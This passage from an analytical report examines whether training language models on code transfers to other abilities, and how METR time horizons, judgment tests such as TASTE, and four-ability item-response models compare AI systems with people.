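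Even a perfect correlation among models would therefore not support the level claim, that a model at human level in programming is also at human level in other fields. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index in November 2026 on tasks from Epoch's work, and both still fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of its own employees. People are hard to add to the index because most of them do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that no single number can reproduce both patterns.

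## Whether training on code improves other abilities

Developers usually improve many abilities at once, so the scores of existing models cannot show whether a single ability accounts for them all. Researchers can test this with an experiment in which they take two copies of a model, train one on code, and test both on something else. If the trained copy does better, researchers say the training has transferred. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, such as another kind of programming. Far transfer is improvement on very different ones, such as giving advice or working out what someone else believes. Mathematics lies somewhere in between, because the subject is different but a computer can still check the answers.

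Researchers can run this experiment at three stages of a model's training. They can change the share of code in pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They can fine-tune the model on solved examples from one field, which it learns to imitate. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training makes the behavior that led to good results more likely.

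### More code in pretraining

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. In one series, each model was trained on the same amount of data and only the share of code differed. The model with 25% code was the best at reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher than the model with no code. (Score differences here are relative, so a rise from 50 points to 51.7 counts as 3.4%.) But its knowledge of facts was 3.4% worse. Knowledge fell by 31% with 75% code and by 86% with only code.

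Some of that loss has little to do with code itself. The total amount of training data was fixed, so code replaced text from which the model could have learned facts. The order of training also mattered. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text was 8.8% better at reasoning in ordinary language than one trained on the same amount of text alone, so code did help, but only modestly.

Training on code may help some kinds of common sense and harm others. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares billion-parameter models trained on nine pretraining mixtures with 25 to 45% code. Models trained on more code did worse on two tests of physical common sense, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77, and somewhat better on a test of social common sense, with a correlation of 0.51. With only nine mixtures, a correlation weaker than about 0.67 could plausibly be due to chance, so the evidence for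 harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. If code simply raised one general ability, physical common sense should have improved too.

### Imitating solutions and finding them

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two later training stages using mathematics instead of code. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for each correct answer.

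| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Healthcare exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a passage, in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The copy that imitated solutions nearly doubled its mathematics score but got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. So a model can improve greatly in one field and decline in another, even though scores in the two fields correlate strongly across models. Training with reinforcement learning did not cause these declines. When Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 existing models, those trained with reinforcement learning also kept or improved their other skills more consistently.

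They summarise transfer with an index, the average relative gain in other fields divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 29%, but without the last row of the table the index falls to about 5%. A model that scores only 10% on questions about a passage it has been given is probably failing for a simple reason, such as not answering in the expected form. Training on mathematics may have fixed that without improving its understanding of conversation.

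The harm from imitation may also be partly temporary. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance in other fields can fall and then recover as fine-tuning continues, so a short experiment may end before the recovery. Fine-tuning on good worked solutions consistently improved performance in other fields, but it also made the models less safe.

### Reinforcement learning on code alone

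Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested whether such gains reach fields that the training left out. They first compared 18 existing models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, models trained on code, mathematics or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

Those models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. The copy trained on code got better at code and significantly worse at the law, finance and medicine tests. Training on mathematics helped with programming more than training on code helped with mathematics.

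Some of the scores are suspiciously low, which weakens this apparently strong evidence against a single underlying ability. One of the 18 models started at 3.26% on a set of medical questions answered only with "yes", "no" or "maybe", where guessing would get about a third right. Most of its answers must have failed for reasons unrelated to medicine, so a change in its score is weak evidence about medical reasoning.

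In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on code improved performance in most other subjects for a model that had already learned to follow instructions. For a model fresh from pretraining, the rigid format of the code problems affected its answers to other questions, and the grading program could not always find them. The study also found that training on mathematics often lowered programming scores, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. With small models, the result seems to depend heavily on which model the training starts from.

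### What coding agents learn

The long repair jobs that coding agents do might teach more general skills than writing short programs does. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, had two Qwen2.5 models imitate about 13,000 runs in which another model, GLM-4.7, repaired real Python projects. They then tested both on other subjects:

| Test | Change, 32 billion parameters | Change, 72 billion parameters |
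|---|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval) | +29.1 | +9.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | +8.2 | +12.2 |
| University science problems (SciBench) | +4.8 | +4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | +5.8 | +8.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | +1.4 | +2.9 |

Scores rose on questions that take several steps to work out and barely changed on questions that test recall. That is plausible, since repairing software gives a model plenty of practice at working step by step and teaches it few facts about history. But the trained models were compared with models that had only been pretrained, and almost any good fine-tuning might have helped those models answer questions properly. The trained models may also have learned GLM-4.7's general way of reasoning. To rule this out, Fu and colleagues would have needed a third group that imitated GLM-4.7 on something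 other than code.

Two developers report different results from using reinforcement learning to train models on code. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes gains in mathematics, general reasoning and other kinds of agent work after training on more than 100,000 coding tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning limited to code and search brought no improvement on three tests in which agents serve simulated customers or operate other software, though training on a wide variety of invented tasks did improve the results. The models and tests differ, so both reports could be right, but DeepSeek's result shows that training an agent on code does not always make it better at other work with tools.

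The largest model in any of these experiments is Kimi K2.7 Code, with a trillion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,700 new tasks. The reward was the share of the requested checks that its work passed, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before. After training, the model did better on all six benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, and from one task in 20 to five in 20 on SWE-Marathon, where agents spend hours building complete systems.

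All six benchmarks consist of programming or command-line work, so this is near transfer. The mistakes that disappeared were in finishing the work. Before training, the typical failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case, the model had built nearly all of a feature with 20 listed requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. After training, it more often checked every requirement and found its own ways to test the result. On a physics-style equation, a type of problem absent from its training, it tested its solver on a made-up case with a known answer. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge. Many agents in SWE-CoWork's simulated software company lacked this skill, which office workers need as much as programmers do.

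If training on code improves other abilities, training on office work should also improve programming. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model solved 77 tasks it had previously failed. Since the net gain was about 42 tasks, it must also have failed about 35 it had previously solved, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance. After the training, it ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and its fixes were about a quarter as long as before. A companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), reports a smaller gain of 2.8 points on command-line tasks.

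This is some of the best evidence that programming shares an ability with other work, but it comes from a single training run, which began with the model imitating 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model. There was no comparison with an equal amount of software training. Surge AI, the company behind both studies, supplies training tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that they help with many kinds of work.

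Other studies suggest that how a training task makes an agent work matters more than the task's subject. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), writing short programs prepared agents poorly for repairing whole projects, and writing documentation for such projects prepared them better. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compares agents trained in different simulated environments. Agents kept more of their skill in other environments if their training required them to take in a lot of information and make long plans. Those trained on a box-pushing puzzle kept more than those trained on realistic household chores.

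### Writing, social understanding and judgment

Nearly all these results come from tasks with checkable answers. There is much less evidence about whether training on code helps with work that has no single right answer.

Aryabumi and colleagues compared models' answers to 200 open-ended questions unrelated to code. Against the text-only model, models pretrained partly on code had a win rate 6.6 percentage points higher than their loss rate. With 200 questions, that gap is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The judge was a language model, and the models it compared had only 470 million parameters and wrote far worse than people do.

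Researchers often measure social understanding with theory-of-mind tests, which ask what a character in a story knows or believes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models do better on these tests after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The proposed explanation is that they cope better with changes in how a story is told, not that they have learned a new way to reason about people. That would still be useful, but the tests only include questions with a correct answer, unlike social tasks such as calming an angry customer.

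Training for creativity has also carried over to code, though weakly. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) rewarded models for making associations between ideas. Storytelling improved most and programming least, and one model got worse at programming.

People show a similar pattern when they learn to program. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) pooled 539 results from 105 studies. On average, learners scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than comparison groups on tests of programming and other skills, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 69th percentile. The effect was 0.75 on tests of programming itself (near transfer) and moderate on tests of other skills (far transfer). The near-transfer estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.39 to 1.11), so the true difference between the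 two may be smaller.

Far transfer therefore does occur in people, but it is weak evidence that training on code would give a model general human-level ability. A child in a programming class already has the basic abilities that people share, and the class only has to improve them. Training on code would have to supply whatever abilities the model lacks, including the ability to learn during use.

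### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models far weaker than the best current ones, and it is hard to tell which way that biases the results. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* gives a reason to expect more transfer in strong models. Strong models trained on a simple arithmetic game learned to go back and correct a wrong step, which is useful in almost any task, while weaker models learned only to write longer answers.

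But Hu and colleagues found the reverse when they compared different sizes of the same models. As model size increased, gains within the trained field grew more than gains outside it. Aryabumi and colleagues also saw a sharper trade-off between programming and ordinary language in their larger models. None of these comparisons used models close to frontier size, and the one experiment with a trillion-parameter model tested only technical work.

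Frontier developers also train their models on many fields at once, so these models have probably already learned much of what the small models learned from code, such as answering in the right form or working in steps. More training on code might therefore improve their other abilities less than the experiments suggest.

A better test would compare how much training on code improves other abilities with how strongly those abilities correlate with programming across models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models that score 10 points higher in programming tend to score 8 points higher in giving legal advice. If training on code alone adds 10 points in programming and 8 in legal advice, one shared ability could explain the whole correlation. If it adds nothing in legal advice, the correlation comes from developers training models in both. If there is one shared ability, training on law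 should also improve programming, and the gains should not shrink as the tasks become less alike.

The gains from training on code so far seem to shrink as tasks become less like programming. Transfer is fairly strong from one kind of programming to another and inconsistent from code to mathematics, science and office work, and it has hardly been measured for writing and judgment. This pattern fits a set of shared working habits, such as planning, keeping track of requirements and checking results, better than either one general ability or entirely separate skills. Such habits help most where a model can find out whether it has succeeded. A high programming score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can do other long tasks whose results can be checked, but much weaker evidence that it can judge which of two research projects is worth a year's work.

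## METR's time horizons in software, other fields and work that needs judgment

If programming ability carries over mainly to work with checkable results, models should be closer to human level at such work than at tasks that call for judgment. This is hard to test with benchmark scores, because 60% on a coding benchmark and 60% on a science exam may be very different achievements. METR instead rates each task by how long it takes people, so it can express a model's ability in any field as minutes or hours of human work.

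### The 50% time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It indicates how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people when they succeed.

METR first times people on a set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index:

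p = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

- p is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is how long the task takes people.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β (beta) is the slope, or how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, about the average on METR's original software tasks. A 30-minute task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so log₂(h / t) is 2 and the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2), or 77%. Its chance is 50% on a two-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour one.

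On the same curve, this model's horizon would be about 24 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time, and about 36 seconds if it had to succeed 99% of the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on an earlier set of tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

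### Who the models are compared with

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

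These people are skilled but new to the task, so METR likens two hours of their work to two hours from a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project from earlier conversations and from working with the code might finish the same job much sooner. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do a full day of an experienced employee's work.

A horizon also does not show whether the model is better or worse than the people METR timed. METR leaves their failed attempts out of its task times because many failures had causes that do not apply to models. A task that only one person in three can complete in ten hours therefore still counts as a ten-hour task. A model with a ten-hour horizon is at people's level if they fail half of all ten-hour tasks, but well below them if they nearly always succeed.

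*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how they compare with people, and inferring general parity from programming requires that comparison.

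### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's original tasks covered only software and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for other fields from published scores on nine existing benchmarks, without new experiments. It combined these scores with estimates of how long each benchmark's tasks take people, and looked for the horizon that would produce each model's score.

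Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 40. If the slope is 0.6, a model with a 20-minute horizon would complete 65% of the short tasks and 35% of the long ones. A model that scores 50% overall therefore has a horizon of about 20 minutes. METR had to assume the slope of 0.6 for benchmarks that had only an overall score available, so its estimates for any one benchmark are rough.

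In software, science questions and contest mathematics, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Self-driving horizons grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

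At the time, the gap was good evidence against inferring general ability from programming. A model could do software tasks that took professionals well over an hour, yet it often failed at computer tasks that took people a few minutes. But the cause may have been quite narrow. On OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, 75% of the failures its makers examined were due to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR thought this might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models could read the structure of a web page as text.

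A ratio between two horizons can also exaggerate the gap in ability. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 software tasks. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows the same pattern, much of the increase from a two-minute horizon to a 100-minute one required little improvement in ability.

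Models have since passed those levels. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported a score of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before scored 72.4% on the original version. The two scores are not exactly comparable, but the model was at least close to the students' level eight months after METR's study. The tasks typically take people only a few minutes, so the result does not show that models can do long stretches of computer work.

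METR's comparison also left out most kinds of work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly do not test. METR expected all the benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same fields, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. A model's horizon on such tasks does not measure how well it does work that is hard to score.

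### From minutes to a working week

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's software tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR had actually timed people on just five of those. It estimated the rest. The choice of tasks mattered too, since the revised set raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave METR's estimate for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, which had a very wide margin of error:

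| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a new set, which includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and more tasks that are open-ended.

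Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress was near the top of the range she expected.

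The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so "a working week" is approximate. It is also the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If the slope is 0.6, as in the earlier example, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people about eight hours and 99% of tasks that take them about 12 minutes. An employer who needs nearly every job done correctly would still have to check most of the work.

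### METR's tests of judgment

Programming and mathematics consist largely of verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, for example by running tests or verifying a proof. The results of judgment tasks, such as choosing a research direction, are hard or slow to check. METR added judgment tasks in November because AI research depends on them, and it wants to know how close models are to automating that research.

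One of them asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own work. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR also rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, so the bar must be lower than being useful to METR. Models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The models have therefore improved noticeably, but a few verbal grades are too little evidence to tell how fast, or when a model will produce an evaluation that METR would use.

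The human standard here is also stricter than the one for software. A software time horizon compares a model with a skilled newcomer, but a useful evaluation has to meet the needs of specialists who know METR's research well. A freelance engineer who had never worked at METR might also fail to design a useful evaluation. To measure how much of the gap is due to judgment, METR would need to give the same assignment to people who know as little about its work as the models do.

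Models did worse than people on another task, which asked them to score philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), in September when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. LMCA contains over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Scoring arguments avoids the problem with the evaluation designs, since it does not require knowing what METR needs. But the answers cannot be checked automatically, so the results depend on whose opinion of the arguments counts as correct.

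A single model can show this contrast. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. This was only one task, but the mistakes are hard to attribute to weak programming because they concerned what to aim for, which a coding benchmark usually specifies in its instructions and tests.

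METR does not have enough judgment tasks to calculate a horizon for them. Matt Putz, a researcher who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

### Horizons for everyday work

The ordinary work that people give to AI falls between METR's software tasks and its judgment tasks. Some of it is easy to check, but the instructions are often incomplete and success is partly a matter of opinion. METR has found that models do worse on such messy tasks, and that their results drop considerably when people assess the whole work, as in its study of which patches maintainers would accept. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

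Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he estimated that the horizon for real work was 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. From METR's data for comparable models, he derived horizons of roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied.

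These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the METR figures from scores on Epoch AI's index, and the companies' tasks and standards of success differ from METR's. Some failures probably happened because an employee left out information that a colleague would have known. Still, the gap is about as large as the one METR found between software and visual computer use in 2025, and here much of the work on both sides of the comparison is technical. So even within technical work, a long time horizon on well-specified tasks is a poor guide to how long a job a model can handle in practice.

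### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one kind of judgment, whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Models only had to choose, so weak writing or an unfinished program could not lower their scores. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

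In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two models scored close to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. If judgment improved along with programming, these models should have done better than the August models.

With only 92 pairs, though, guessing would give a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best score in August is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the apparent decline since then could be chance. The gap between models and people is more reliable, because a model that agreed with the experts 77% of the time on average would almost never score as low as 60% on 92 pairs.

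Experts can be wrong too, but random errors in their labels would not explain the gap. Suppose each expert picks the better proposal 87% of the time and their errors are independent. Two experts would then agree on about 77% of the pairs (0.87² + 0.13²), because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. A model that agrees with them 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. The errors make both people and models look less accurate than they are, but the model's 64% is still far below the experts' 87%.

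Errors that experts share are a bigger problem. If AI safety researchers all favour fashionable topics, they will agree with one another more often than they are right. A model that favoured other topics would get a low score even if it picked the more valuable research as often as the researchers did. To rule this out, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results, which could take years.

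### Separate ability or slower training?

One explanation for these results is that judgment is a separate ability that lags behind programming. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score thousands of attempts quickly, which is possible for a program but not for a research strategy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. If judgment is separate, developers could improve a model's programming for years without making it much better at choosing what to work on.

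The alternative is that programming and judgment draw on the same ability, and that models seem worse at judgment because developers have trained them less on it and the tests are noisier. *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) makes the most detailed case for something close to this. Todd argues that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. He sees verifiability as a matter of degree. Developers can use the same training methods on tasks that are harder to check, though the training takes longer, and some of what models learn from checkable tasks carries over. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on such tasks and finds rapid progress nearly everywhere, but he allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

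METR's evaluation-design results fit Todd's account fairly well, since models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. The results would also fit the view that judgment is a separate ability that developers have begun to train. TASTE gives some support to this second view, because newer models did no better on it, but it is too small to show that judgment has stopped improving. Noise alone explains little of the gap between models and people, because random errors can hide small improvements but do not make models consistently worse than people on the same questions.

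Lack of training is harder to rule out. If it is the main cause, models should improve quickly once developers train them on many judgment tasks with careful human grading, and the gains should carry over to kinds of judgment they weren't trained on. If judgment consists of many separate skills, each would need its own training. The experiments on transfer from code don't settle this because they hardly tested judgment.

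Both explanations imply that a model can currently be far better at programming than at judgment, relative to people. That counts against the level claim, which is about what a model can do now. The dispute matters more for the causal claim, because if Todd is right, a model that programs well today is a fairly good sign that later models will have good judgment too.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have one of about 24 minutes in work that lagged by two years. Recent progress in computer use suggests that a gap this large can close quickly, at least on short tasks. But developers could train models on such tasks as they did on programming, because a computer can check within seconds whether a model has saved a file in the right folder, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research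 project was worth doing.

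## Comparing models with people, ability by ability

Time horizons measure the length of the tasks a model can complete in a given field, but not which abilities it lacks. A model may complete a long task without an ability that any person would use for it. To find out whether models match people in memory or abstract reasoning, researchers need to compare their scores on tests of those abilities.

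To compare models with people, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, started from existing benchmark scores and used a statistical model to infer the abilities behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues instead started from a list of human abilities and looked for tests of each.

### Four scales for models and people

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number and does not include people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* added human groups to that scale, but a single number could not fit both human and model scores. In September 2026, the lab published a version with four abilities.

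Its method is multidimensional item response theory. Each test-taker, whether a model or a group of people, has four abilities, and each benchmark has four weights for how much those abilities count towards its score:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

- θ₁ to θ₄ (theta) are the test-taker's abilities.
- a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's weights.
- b is the benchmark's difficulty.
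- c is the score that guessing would earn, such as 25% on questions with four options.
- σ is the logistic function, as in Epoch's index.

Suppose a benchmark gives agent ability a weight of 1 and scientific knowledge a weight of 0.5, with a difficulty of 2 and no credit for guessing. A model with agent ability 1 and scientific knowledge 3 has an expected score of σ(1 + 1.5 − 2), or 62%. A person with agent ability 2 and scientific knowledge 1 has the same expected score, σ(2 + 0.5 − 2). The person is better at agent work, but the model makes up for it by knowing more. Only scores on benchmarks with different weights can show this difference.

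The lab treated nine human groups as test-takers: average people, skilled generalists, experts in the field, top performers, two groups of high-school students, and committees of average people, of generalists and of experts. It named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models, around August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | graduate-level science questions, chemistry and biology tests, FrontierMath | above all nine human groups |
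| Long agent tasks | SWE-bench Pro, GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index | about level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (all visual puzzles) | probably above average people, below experts |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar tests | unknown, because nobody has run them on recent models |

Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the level claim. The same models score above every group of people in one ability and below experts in another, and the ability closest to software engineering lies in between. SWE-bench Pro also falls on the same scale as other long tasks, rather than with science or puzzles. This agrees with the training experiments, where learning to repair software mostly improved how models carry out long tasks.

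The models' lead in science is the best-supported part of the result, since experts took those tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, people with doctorates in the relevant field scored 81.2% and the best model scored 94.6%. On a chemistry test, the figures were 43.3% and 80.9%. But every model since 2023 is above the human groups on this scale, including some far too weak to do research. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab concludes that these benchmarks mainly reward knowing a little about everything in a field. The lab had cautioned in earlier work that reaching expert level means matching experts' accuracy on closed-ended questions.

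### How little human data there is

The human positions on the other two scales are much less certain. The lab's human data include no scores from SWE-bench Pro or any other programming benchmark. The closest is the human score on OSWorld, which tests short computer tasks. The claim that skilled generalists match the best models at long agent tasks is therefore mostly an extrapolation, and we can infer very little from it about professional engineers.

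The experts' lead in abstract reasoning has a similar problem, because no experts took any of the three puzzle benchmarks that define the scale. Their place on it comes largely from the lab's built-in rule that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The rule may well be right, but training in a field such as chemistry need not help someone solve puzzles made of coloured grids.

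The average test-taker scored 60% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. A panel of people solved nearly all of the puzzles, but that is too high a standard for one person, because a panel can solve puzzles that most of its members fail.

Some of the human groups are also very small. On the hardest questions of one mathematics benchmark, the "skilled generalist" is a single computer science student who does not especially like mathematics, and the "expert" is a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. On other benchmarks, the skilled generalists are science graduates or people with doctorates in unrelated fields. The profile of a skilled generalist therefore combines scores from different people and does not describe any one person.

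Overall, only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, many arrangements of abilities fit equally well. When the lab ran its calculation without extra assumptions, repeated runs gave different answers. It therefore added the ordering of the human groups and a weaker assumption that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last.

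Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently while fitting the scores just as well. In those runs, people are so much weaker at agent tasks that the best models will soon pass every human group, but the models are still below average people in abstract reasoning. So the data do not settle where the best models stand relative to people on either scale. The models' profile is uneven in both solutions, and the four abilities predicted left-out scores far better than one did, so the unevenness is a safer conclusion than any particular ranking.

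The lab also extrapolated recent progress. In the six runs that agreed, models are projected to reach expert level in abstract reasoning by spring 2027 and to surpass a committee of experts at agent tasks by mid-2027. All the uncertainty about how well people perform carries over to these dates, which could be off by several years at 95% confidence.

### An ability that every model lacks

The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers in AI evaluation, has described another weakness of this method that more data would not fix. Statistical methods that discover abilities from scores rely on differences between test-takers, so they will not find an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. The results also change as new models replace old ones. Earlier studies of language models found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on which models and benchmarks they used.

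If all current models lack an ability that people have, human-level performance on programming benchmarks would not show general human-level ability. To find such a gap, researchers have to decide beforehand which abilities to look for.

Hendrycks and colleagues did so by taking their ten abilities from research on human intelligence. They break each one into smaller tasks. For long-term memory storage, a tester might ask a model for the name of a person it met yesterday, the plot of a film it saw last weekend, or an accounting format it learned earlier in the week. Each ability is worth up to 10 points:

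| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
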